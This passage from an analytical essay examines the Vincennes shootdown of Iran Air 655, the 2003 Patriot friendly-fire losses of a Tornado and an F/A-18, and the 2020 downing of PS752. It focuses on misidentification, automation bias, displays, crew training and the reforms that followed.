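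The tactical information coordinator, who made most of the reports, had a display that showed the aircraft climbing. Fogarty suggests that the coordinator may have called out distances that listeners took for altitudes, or confused the two figures on his screen. The distance was falling steadily, so either mistake would have sounded like a descent. Four people believed the aircraft was descending, but Crowe doubted that they had reached that conclusion independently. If they were repeating one voice on the circuit, their agreement added little evidence of a descent.

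### The reassigned track number

Rogers offered another explanation, involving a change in the airliner's track number. When Vincennes first detected the airliner, its computer numbered the track 4474. A minute later, Sides reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131. The computers matched the two tracks as one object, kept the number 4131 and dropped 4474.

The old number was then free for use elsewhere. At 9:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and sent out 4474 as the number of a friendly military aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. In Cox's account, Rogers asked for an update on 4474, meaning the aircraft approaching his ship, and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. The answer described the aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, an American jet descending towards an aircraft carrier.

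Fogarty concluded that the data link had not confused the two tracks, because it never attached one number to two objects at the same time. But even if the computers handled the change of track number correctly, the captain could have gone on using the number he heard first, since he was in the middle of a gun battle.

The tapes provide some support for that. They show that an operator on Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds during the minute after 9:52, when the distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots. That is close to the 445 knots the supervisor remembered and well above the airliner's actual speed. Dotterway's statistical comparison of the crew's recollections with the ship's data also favours Rogers's version, and Dotterway concludes that the failure to tell two aircraft apart mattered more than stress. But the thesis relies partly on interviews with Rogers, and on memories that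 later events may have altered.

The timing is harder to reconcile with a mix-up over the reused track number. The computer dropped 4474 again 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, by about 9:53:44 at the latest. According to Fogarty's evidence, the captain first received an incorrect height report at about 9:53:45 or shortly afterwards. A mistaken answer about 4474 could have started the belief that the airliner was descending, since two operators remembered a descent from as far out as 20 miles, but it can hardly have produced the reports of descent that continued until the launch. The U.S. Naval Institute's case study adds that Rogers had announced his intention to shoot before the airliner came within 20 miles, when, by his own account, the second 4474 had not yet appeared on his screens. The reused number did not create the suspicion, though it may have strengthened his decision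 at the end.

### What USS Sides saw

Sides was about 18 miles from the cruiser and received much the same tracks through the data link. Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, heard Vincennes identify the aircraft as an F-14. He asked whether it was emitting radar signals, and it was not. He had his crew point a missile-guidance radar at it, which usually made Iranian military aircraft turn for home. This one flew on, as an airliner with no radar-warning receiver would.

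Carlson decided the aircraft was no threat because it was climbing, fairly slow and emitting nothing, and no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. Cox writes that Carlson took it for a civilian airliner. But in Carlson's own account, which the U.S. Naval Institute published, he still thought it was an F-14. He learned only after the shot that men in his own control room had recognised the transponder code as that of a commercial flight. One of them remembered that he and a colleague had told the officer in charge of tactics, who did not remember hearing it.

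When Rogers announced that he would fire, Carlson went over the evidence again and began to doubt himself. The Aegis cruiser had better radar and an intelligence team, so he assumed that Rogers knew something he did not, and said nothing. Carlson's ship had all it needed to serve as an independent check, but he deferred to the reputation of the more advanced system. He later accepted part of the blame.

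Carlson's position was easier than Rogers's. Sides was not in the gunfight, and the airliner would pass to one side of Sides while flying almost straight at Vincennes. Even so, his judgement shows that a captain who believed the wrong F-14 label could still conclude, from the aircraft's climb and lack of radar signals, that he had no reason to fire.

### Stress and expectation

Fogarty brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps after seeing how much the testimony differed from the tapes. They proposed that the tactical information coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which, once convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief. By the end he was shouting his reports, and he testified that he spoke in every gap on the circuit because he feared that the fight with the boats was distracting his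 superiors.

This is plausible, but it is a diagnosis made after the event from testimony, and it explains only one man's reports. Those reports reached the captain unchecked because of how the crew had divided its work. Rogers was watching the boats, which he considered the more immediate danger, and relied on his air defence adviser for everything else. That officer also had to talk to headquarters by radio. He could have read the aircraft's height from the console in front of him but did not. He told the inquiry, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," and added that he knew them to be reliable.

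Rogers had moved his best air defence officer into the adviser's seat and left a less experienced one in the post that normally coordinates air defence. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, concluded that this had removed a double check. The tapes show that the less experienced officer pressed the wrong buttons several times, and that a colleague waiting for him pressed a request button more than 20 times before the sequence went through. Unlike some of the Patriot engagements in Iraq in 2003, this engagement was semi-automatic. People had to approve every step, but no step required anyone to check what the aircraft was.

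### The displays

Crowe and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, visited a mock-up of the control room and thought the captain needed a better way to separate crucial information from the rest. The obvious omission from the screens he used was height, which Fogarty called one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. The map was also misleading because it showed the airliner's route as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was a little over three miles from the centre, well inside the corridor, but Rogers counted this against it because the airliners he had seen before kept to the middle.

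Another design fault was that the equipment checked the wrong place for an IFF reply, and the reuse of track numbers was arguably a fault too. Still, several consoles showed the correct height, and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's information alone. The crew was no longer looking for the correct information, though better displays would have made it easier to find.

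The senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that any single piece of information would have settled the matter, since the aircraft was close, silent and still approaching. He argued that the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because the aircraft would still have been labelled "unidentified assumed hostile".

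Rogers recalled 16 considerations in his decision to fire. A few were false, including the descent, the military code and an apparent manoeuvre into an attack position. Most of the rest were true but would also have been true of a late airliner: it came from Bandar Abbas, it flew towards the ship and it did not answer. Carlson had counted the lack of radar signals in the aircraft's favour, but it did not reassure Rogers, because an F-14 can attack with its radar off. Without the false items, Rogers would have had little to distinguish Flight 655 from ordinary traffic, so Crist's view seems stronger.

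### The captain's choices before take-off

The crew had about seven minutes to identify the airliner, and Rogers had less than four after he first heard of it. Critics argue that he had created this pressure himself. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's case study, Vincennes had headed towards the boats at top speed for half an hour, and its helicopter had come under fire after flying closer to them than its orders allowed. The study also cites Crowe's 1992 testimony to Congress that the boats turned towards the cruiser at 9:42, a minute after Rogers had received permission to shoot. It adds that the crew of Sides had already nicknamed the ship "Robocruiser" after an earlier confrontation with an Iranian frigate.

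Rogers said that he had gone north to bring the helicopter back under the protection of his missiles, and he denied entering Iranian waters. The ICAO and the Navy's investigators found that he had entered them. Cox writes that the Navy at first removed this finding from the public version of its investigators' report.

The charge of aggressiveness explains why the ship was in a gunfight beneath an air route, with a jammed gun and a distracted captain, but it explains the misreading of the aircraft much less well. Rogers let the aircraft come ten miles closer than the distance at which he had said he would fire, which a captain eager to shoot is unlikely to have done. By then he could not safely wait much longer, because his missiles became less effective inside ten miles and the Maverick missiles in Iran's arsenal had a range of up to 13.

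### Airliners in a combat area

Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The control tower at Bandar Abbas had warned earlier flights about fighting but did not warn this one. But the shooting began only four minutes before take-off and, according to the case study, it is unclear how controllers or the pilot could have known about it.

Keeping airliners and warships apart would have been difficult in any case. Eighteen air routes covered at least half of the navigable Gulf, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Omani-controlled airspace in one week of July. The American task force first sent its ships an airline timetable on 28 June, five days before the shootdown. Fogarty judged that individual ships could hardly keep such information up to date.

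Judging by traffic alone, an aircraft taking off from Bandar Abbas that Sunday was more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. Six airline departures were due that day, while F-14s had flown one patrol on each of the previous eight days. But the crews' experience gave them reason to expect a military aircraft. Of the 150 challenges that American ships had sent to aircraft in the preceding month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The gun battle also made an air attack more likely, since Iranian fighters had taken off during the fighting in April.

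### Changes after the shootdown

Fogarty recommended that the Navy add an option to show height on its large screens and make the IFF equipment follow the selected track automatically. Crowe asked for a display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. These changes address errors that the tapes had exposed. Fogarty also wanted crews to train with simulated airliners among the attackers and the air defence adviser to give up his radio duties. He wanted airliners to climb to 25,000 feet over land before they crossed the Gulf.

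He recommended no change to the rules of engagement. Crist, however, said he would correct the instruction to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". This was perhaps the report's most direct remedy for coarse classification, because it changed the label first given to an airliner.

Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody faced disciplinary action. Crist had censured one officer, but Carlucci ordered him to withdraw the censure, and Rogers later received the Legion of Merit. Other commanders must have noticed that Stark's captain had been treated differently.

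By then the ship had sent headquarters a false report of an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots, and Crowe had told the public much the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his first statement with Fogarty's findings and found it wrong on speed, altitude and flight path.

No count of near misses before and after 1988 shows how much these changes reduced the risk. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in 2024.

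### Testing crews under stress

After Fogarty called for a study of stress in warship control rooms, the Navy began a larger research programme in 1990, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Psychologists and engineers built a simulated combat information centre and had naval officers work through scenarios in which some contacts were dangerous and others only appeared to be.

One branch of the programme designed a new display for the captain and the officer beside him. It plotted a selected aircraft's height against its distance, so that a climb appeared as a rising line instead of a changing number. The plot also showed the ranges at which the aircraft and the ship could fire on each other. Another panel showed the evidence for and against the aircraft being a threat. This was meant to prevent a repeat of what had happened on Vincennes, where contrary evidence was on consoles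 that the decision-makers were not reading.

A second branch trained crews to pass on information before anyone asked for it and to adjust how they communicated as the workload rose. This training is relevant to the air defence adviser's failure to check what he heard, but a team that communicates more smoothly can also spread a false report faster.

The display was a research prototype. Recognising a real threat sooner might have helped the crew of Stark. For Flight 655, the important measure is how often officers fire on harmless aircraft, and a display that makes them quicker to defend themselves would not necessarily lower that rate.

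## Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft in Iraq, 2003

In Kuwait and Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot batteries trusted screens that showed friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, whereas the crew of Vincennes had the right data on several consoles but acted on something else. Within eleven days, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aviators. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to his jet.

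A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers sit at screens. Several batteries report to a battalion command centre.

### Firing logic from a nuclear defence system

The Army designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft and first fielded it in January 1984. In semi-automatic mode, it was only slightly more automated than the older Hawk system, but automatic mode was a much bigger change. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted that mode's firing logic from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles.

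The United States briefly deployed Safeguard in the 1970s to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once a person gave permission, the computer ran the battle. This was reasonable because nearly everything falling towards the defended sites would have been hostile, and a miss could have been catastrophic. Patriot works much lower, among friendly jets and helicopters, where most tracks are harmless. Firing rules that suit Safeguard can therefore be wrong for Patriot, even if the radar is just as good.

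Operators could turn automatic mode on or off but had few ways to influence its decisions while it ran. Some in the Army wanted to make it the normal way of fighting. Hawley worked on studies that supported the opposite view, at least for defence against aircraft, and the Army initially instructed units not to use it. The mode stayed in the system because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergency.

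The Army brought automatic mode back into use to counter ballistic missiles. From 1988 it upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ones, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but nothing went badly wrong, and the Army left the war with great confidence in the mode. Some of that confidence was misplaced even for missiles. Congress's General Accounting Office later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's repost of a 2004 NBC story.

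In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about automatic mode but failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and trained them less. By 2002 its guidance named automatic engagement as the default, according to a 2024 study of automation bias by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### False missiles before the invasion

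The Army had other warnings. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, recalled in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests had exposed trouble telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriot also targeted friendly aircraft in an evaluation in March 2000 and an exercise in April 2002.

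In the weeks before the invasion, false missile tracks began to appear on Patriot screens in Kuwait. Riggs (2004), a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battalion, describes the problem in *Blue On Blue*. Most of the false tracks did not correspond to any real object, but some were friendly aircraft. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the crew not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

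The battalion reported the problem to higher command daily. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks on the training equipment, so crews could not practise recognising them. A battery in Jordan had already encountered the same problem, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about it.

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. Early on 23 March, local time, Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

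The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on the screen, coming straight at them. They believed it was homing in on their radar, queried the track by IFF, got no reply and fired. According to the board, they had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal (2004) adds that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and fired at a range of 25 km. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes, but that includes the interceptor's flight.

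The software had classified the track by its speed, range, height and angle of descent, among other things. The Army had set very wide limits to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a jet descending towards an airfield near the battery fell within them. An RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met the criteria.

The board thought the Army should have set much tighter limits, based on the weapons Iraq actually had. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles in the war, according to a British press report archived by the AI Incident Database (2004). If so, every anti-radiation missile alarm was false.

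The Patriot crew's IFF query was a weak check because the software already used the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. A second query could help only if a temporary fault had prevented the first reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed without its crew knowing, most likely because of a power failure that did not trigger the cockpit warning. Ground staff had tested the encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission.

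Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, and McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, treats it as the loss of a second check. The codes may have been less useful than this suggests, because a power failure that disabled Mode 4 could also have disabled Mode 1.

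A link to the wider air picture would have been a more independent source of information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a fuller picture the crew would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. McCarthy argues that the relay was too slow for identifying one track within a minute, but the battalion could have used it beforehand to tell the crew to narrow the missile criteria. The crew could have entered the new limits by hand.

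According to the Defense Science Board (2005), Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The self-defence rule covered the shot at the Tornado only because the software had misclassified the aircraft as one of these missiles.

The Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crew had waited. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed. But the Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice with false alarms. Waiting would also have endangered the Patriot crew if the original classification had been correct.

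US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side: the missile criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and firing doctrine, the battery's isolation and its IFF procedures. The British list is the more useful explanation because some transponders will always fail, and a battery that depends on all of them working will eventually fire on a friendly aircraft.

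The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check with a control authority after each take-off. Such a check might well have caught the fault in ZG710 hours before a Patriot battery shot the aircraft down. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF also planned to fit new IFF equipment to all its Tornado GR4s by mid-2007.

### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon Patriot crews had been guarding against. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, AP reported the next day. The pilot's mistake was similar to that of the crew that shot down the Tornado. He knew from the radar lock that someone was targeting him, but he misjudged who it was.

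### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system engaged it.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission over Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which draws on Central Command's summary, and Hawley's account together give this sequence:

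1. A Patriot battery detects what looks like an Iraqi missile near Karbala and reports it to the command centre, which also designates it a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, detects the same apparent missile and concludes that it is the target.
3. The tactical director at the command centre orders, "Bring your launchers to ready."
4. The batteries are in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fires.

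According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do. The Post reports that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which makes the shot sound deliberate. The part of the official summary that NBC News Clone quotes fits Hawley's version better, because it says that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that someone violated the procedures for doing so.

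The standby rule left only one safeguard between the software's decision to fire and a launch. An order to end standby sounded like preparation but in effect approved the launch, so the safeguard worked only if the person ending standby remembered that doing so meant firing.

Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference created the track and that there was no missile. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggests how this could happen. He describes two similar radars following the same aircraft. A radar works out distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If it mistakes an echo of its neighbour's pulse for its own, the timing is wrong.

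Let *dt* be the difference between the times at which the two radars sent their pulses, and *dR* the difference in the distance the pulses travelled. The measured round trip is then wrong by

*dL* = *c* × *dt* + *dR*,

where *c* is the speed of light. The distance to the object is wrong by half of *dL*. With equal paths, for example, a difference of 10 microseconds would put a ghost target 1.5 km nearer or farther than the real aircraft. If that difference then grew by 10 microseconds every second, the ghost would move at 1.5 km per second relative to the aircraft, a speed more like a ballistic missile's than a jet's.

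MIT Technology Review describes a further step in the hypothesis, in which the system associates the ghosts with real aircraft nearby. This could help explain why the F/A-18 was so close to the false track. Hawley thinks the interceptor, which has its own seeker for the last part of its flight, searched for a ballistic missile, found none and homed in on the jet.

Central Command's summary says the matching reports made operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". But if the radars were interfering with each other, the same interference could have produced both reports.

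According to Riggs's unnamed Army sources, the other F/A-18 also began to appear as a ballistic missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles to the south. The officers there had orders to launch but held their fire while they examined the flight data. The crew that shot down White's jet could have opened a display showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. The southern battery was farther from the supposed target and had more time.

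The next day, the sources say, the screen at the battery that had fired showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. If the story is accurate, the officers' distrust prevented more shootdowns before anyone had repaired the software. It could also have led to deaths if one of the 15 had been a real missile.

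These details need some caution. Riggs says in one place that the screen showed the Tornado as a cruise missile and in another that it showed a ballistic missile, while the British inquiry found that the system had labelled it an "anti-radiation missile". Riggs also reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so its account cannot be checked against recordings like those that exposed the errors aboard Vincennes.

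An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. White radioed that he had seen two missiles launch, and they hit him less than ten seconds later, so the director had very little time to learn that the target was friendly and abort. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

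### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

The Defense Science Board's ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile understates how many chances Patriot had to misidentify a friendly aircraft. The board noted that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the region could in principle have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. With 41,000 coalition sorties, there were about 2.5 million possible encounters, enough that a fault occurring once in a million encounters could have caused two or three shootdowns. The true number of encounters was smaller, because many flights never came near most of the batteries.

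Patriot looks much worse when judged by its shots. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley counted 11 engagements by American units, of which nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Both figures describe the same performance, and they differ because there were so few enemy missiles to shoot at.

The board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It rated eight of the nine interceptions successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the Iraqi missiles engaged caused damage or deaths. The missiles were slow and did not break up in flight as Scuds had in 1991, but their short range and the need to hit them at high altitude made interception harder. Any remedy that made Patriot slower to fire would have put some of this protection at risk.

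The task force identified three main shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the members were puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft did not share and match their tracks well enough, which left some batteries operating largely on their own. Patriot also operated mostly automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks of a kind Iraq had not mounted. The members called for more operator control, better IFF and safe return corridors for friendly aircraft.

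### How the Navy used Aegis

The Navy's Aegis can also fire without human approval. CSET found that Aegis and Patriot have similar automatic functions, but that the Navy and Army had organised their crews around them very differently.

On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. The crew can also turn on parts of the identification process separately. One set of rules sends IFF queries to aircraft in a chosen area, another assigns identities, and a third removes tracks that look like clutter. This lets the crew automate routine work without handing over the decision to fire. Patriot's automatic mode was closer to all or nothing, and its operators learned to trust the result.

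This makes the Navy's approach look safer, but the evidence is limited. CSET gives no error rates for the two systems, and it cites Vincennes as a reminder that a crew can misread correct data. Distrusting the equipment also does not always protect an unidentified aircraft. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF might be faulty, but told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if they had little time and could not get the right reply.

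### Taking away the right to fire

After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically approved each shot. Patriots launched no more interceptors during the campaign, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft.

Under the rule, a crew could no longer fire on the grounds that a missile was coming at them, which is how a wrong label had led to the Tornado's loss. The rule could also have prevented a shot like the one at the F/A-18, if the approving headquarters had its own information and did not simply accept the battalion's report.

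The order's effect on missile defence never became clear, because the batteries had no more Iraqi ballistic missiles to shoot at. Hawley argues that such missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to obtain permission, and that the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The absence of further accidents is therefore weak evidence that the order worked, since a system that does not fire cannot hit friendly aircraft. It is still some evidence, because false tracks continued to appear. A fair test would need real missiles and friendly aircraft in the same airspace, and would count both the missiles let through and the friendly aircraft fired on.

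Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot. This is stricter than the example in the Joint Chiefs' manual of the same year, which lets the batteries decide whether to fire on ballistic missiles.

*Fact*, a National Interest article about pilots' fear of Patriot, reports that commanders also barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes during the war and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. An unencrypted reply is easier for an enemy to imitate, but Iraq had so few aircraft in the air that the added reliability probably outweighed this risk.

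### Changes to controls, links and training

The Army later replaced the standby practice with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. According to Armed Forces Journal, it has the same effect as keeping launchers on standby but without the drawbacks. It addresses the fault in the F/A-18 case because bringing a launcher to ready no longer has to serve as consent. It would have done less for the Tornado, which was destroyed after a person decided to fire.

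Better links and software address that case more directly. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios to connect the battalion centre with the headquarters responsible for identification and engagement, and software to classify objects and match tracks more accurately. The Army said that lessons from the war had already improved Patriot's performance, but it gave no error rates from before and after the changes.

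Training was harder to reform. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory studied the question for months and traced the shootdowns to designers who had automated whatever they could and left people to watch for errors, and to crews who trusted the automation too much. The team put little of the blame on the crews, who had done what the Army taught them.

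The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that drilled fixed procedures at the expense of judgement. Afterwards, the Army added situations like those of 2003 to its courses and taught operators to question the system's labels. It also added oversight to the chain of command for engagements. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong. But the Army did not lengthen training by much, and routine transfers still moved soldiers out of their posts before they became experts.

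His team also tested a course with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit, using expert instructors and repeated practice on skills that crews lacked. The results were positive. The Army let units acquire the training equipment but mostly did not adopt the teaching method, which the team thought mattered more.

A later operational test gave some support to the team's concern. The Pentagon's director of testing, Michael Gilmore, concluded that Patriot had become so complex that it required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

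### Errors in later tests

Hawley reported in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot's software upgrades, especially when operators faced new situations outside the script. This is the most direct evidence on whether the remedies worked, and it is discouraging. Hawley had long access to the system, but he had also been warning about its automation since 1992. He gives no number of tests or errors, so his account cannot show whether mistakes became rarer. Testers may also have deliberately made the scenarios harder than ordinary operations.

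He does not oppose automatic firing altogether. In an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, operators who insist on controlling each engagement could let some through. He wants crews expert enough to know when to rely on the software and when to question it.

Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026. Some early reports blamed Patriot, but CENTCOM's announcement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), did not identify the weapon.

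## Airliners shot down near Tehran in 2020 and Grozny in 2024

On 8 January 2020 the crew of an Iranian missile launcher near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. They made much the same mistake as the Patriot crew that had shot down the Tornado. The Iranian crew were expecting missiles, had a poor link to their headquarters and fired at an aircraft coming towards them.

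Five days earlier, an American drone strike near Baghdad had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. At about 2:00 Tehran time on the 8th, Iran retaliated by firing some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American and allied troops. Iran expected a counterstrike, so the Revolutionary Guard placed mobile launchers around the capital. One was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and short-range missiles and has a crew of three or four. It stood west of Tehran, near the path airliners take out of the international airport.

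Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force, later said that the air defence network had warned its units several times of incoming cruise missiles. The United States did not strike back, and the airport stayed open all night.

Iran gave its account in the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) and in a final report in March 2021. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, had a team of officials check that account against public evidence, expert advice and secret intelligence. The team published its findings in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021).

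### From detection to the second missile

From 4:00, airliners needed military approval to start their engines. The pilots of Flight PS752 asked for clearance at 5:51 and received it within four minutes. They took off late, at 6:12, because ground staff had to unload some baggage. One part of Iran's military had therefore approved the flight about 20 minutes before another part shot it down.

According to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran, the launcher's operator detected the aircraft at 6:13:56. He tried to report it to the air defence coordination centre 25 seconds later, but the message did not get through. He fired after another 20 seconds, and the missile exploded near the airliner 18 seconds later. His radar showed the target still flying, and he fired again 12 seconds after the explosion. The aircraft caught fire and crashed at 6:18.

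Hajizadeh said that the operator had 10 seconds to decide. Iran's own times, accurate to about three seconds, show that the operator had 45 seconds between detection and launch. That was less than the Patriot crew had before they fired at the Tornado, but it was enough time to look at the target's height and speed.

Iran's investigators describe a chain of four errors. The crew had moved the launcher without realigning it with north, so every direction on the screen was off by 107 degrees. A message to the coordination centre did not get through, and the operator mistook the airliner for a threat and fired without the required permission. The investigators argue that avoiding any one of these errors would have prevented the shootdown.

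### How a heading error hid the airport

A launcher's radar measures the directions of objects relative to the vehicle, so the computer needs the vehicle's heading to show them on a map. If that heading is wrong by 107 degrees, every object's position on the screen is rotated around the launcher by the same angle.

Iran published the true and false directions of Flight PS752 at the moment of detection but not its distance, so the positions below assume 20 km. Directions are measured clockwise from north.

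| | In reality | On the operator's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the launcher | 143° (south-east) | 250° (west-south-west) |
| Position, if 20 km away | 12 km east and 16 km south | 19 km west and 7 km south |
| Course | 309° (north-west) | 56° (north-east) |
| Angle between its course and a line straight to the launcher | 14° | 14° |

The false figures are simply the true ones plus 107 degrees, less a full circle for the course. (Iran's text gives the false course as 52 degrees, but Janes noticed that the accompanying map has 56, which is what the sum gives.)

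The heading error changed only where the aircraft seemed to have come from. An object climbing out of the south-east, where the airport lay, was almost certainly an airliner, but the error made this one seem to approach Tehran from the south-west, the direction of Iraq, where the crew expected an attack to come from. The error did not affect the aircraft's apparent distance, speed or height. The airliner really was flying almost straight at the launcher and, on the assumed distance, would have passed within 5 km of it.

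Crews often have an assigned sector to watch, so the error may also have had this crew watching the wrong part of the sky. If their orders were to watch the approach from Iraq, they would have been watching the airport instead, and departing airliners would have appeared where they expected missiles. Experts consulted by the Government of Canada thought this could have made the operator fixate on targets in that sector and neglect other evidence.

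That other evidence was fairly good. The airliner was climbing at an ordinary speed, whereas an attacking cruise missile would normally stay low. It is uncertain how clearly the operator could see this, because nobody outside Iran knows how precisely this launcher displayed height, and the main screen on such systems typically shows the same symbol for every unidentified object. The Canadian team gives two answers on whether a Tor operator can distinguish a cruise missile from a large airliner. In one place it writes that a launcher in good condition should let him do so, which would mean he overlooked information he had. In another it writes that the system cannot easily make the distinction by itself, which would mean the launcher was unsafe beside an airport without outside help.

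IFF might not have helped. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian IFF equipment may send its interrogation signals on a different radio band from the one civil transponders use. The Canadian team could not establish whether this launcher had such equipment or whether it was switched on. Tor launchers also have a television camera, which might have picked up the airliner's flashing lights in the dark.

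### Nine earlier departures

Both governments accept that the aircraft was on its normal route with nothing wrong on board, that a Tor-M1 fired two missiles at it, and that the operator mistook it for a threat. The Government of Canada found no evidence that the attack was planned, and none contradicting the claim that the operator fired without permission. It also considers a large heading error consistent with the launcher's design, but disputes how long the error lasted and who should have noticed it.

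Hajizadeh had said that the launcher reached its position around midnight. Nine airliners left the airport between then and the departure of Flight PS752, eight of them after the missile attack on Iraq. If the error was present from the start, each of those flights would also have appeared in the wrong place, and an operator who followed procedure would have asked the coordination centre about them. The Canadians argue that officers there had many chances to notice that the operator was reporting airliners in the wrong place.

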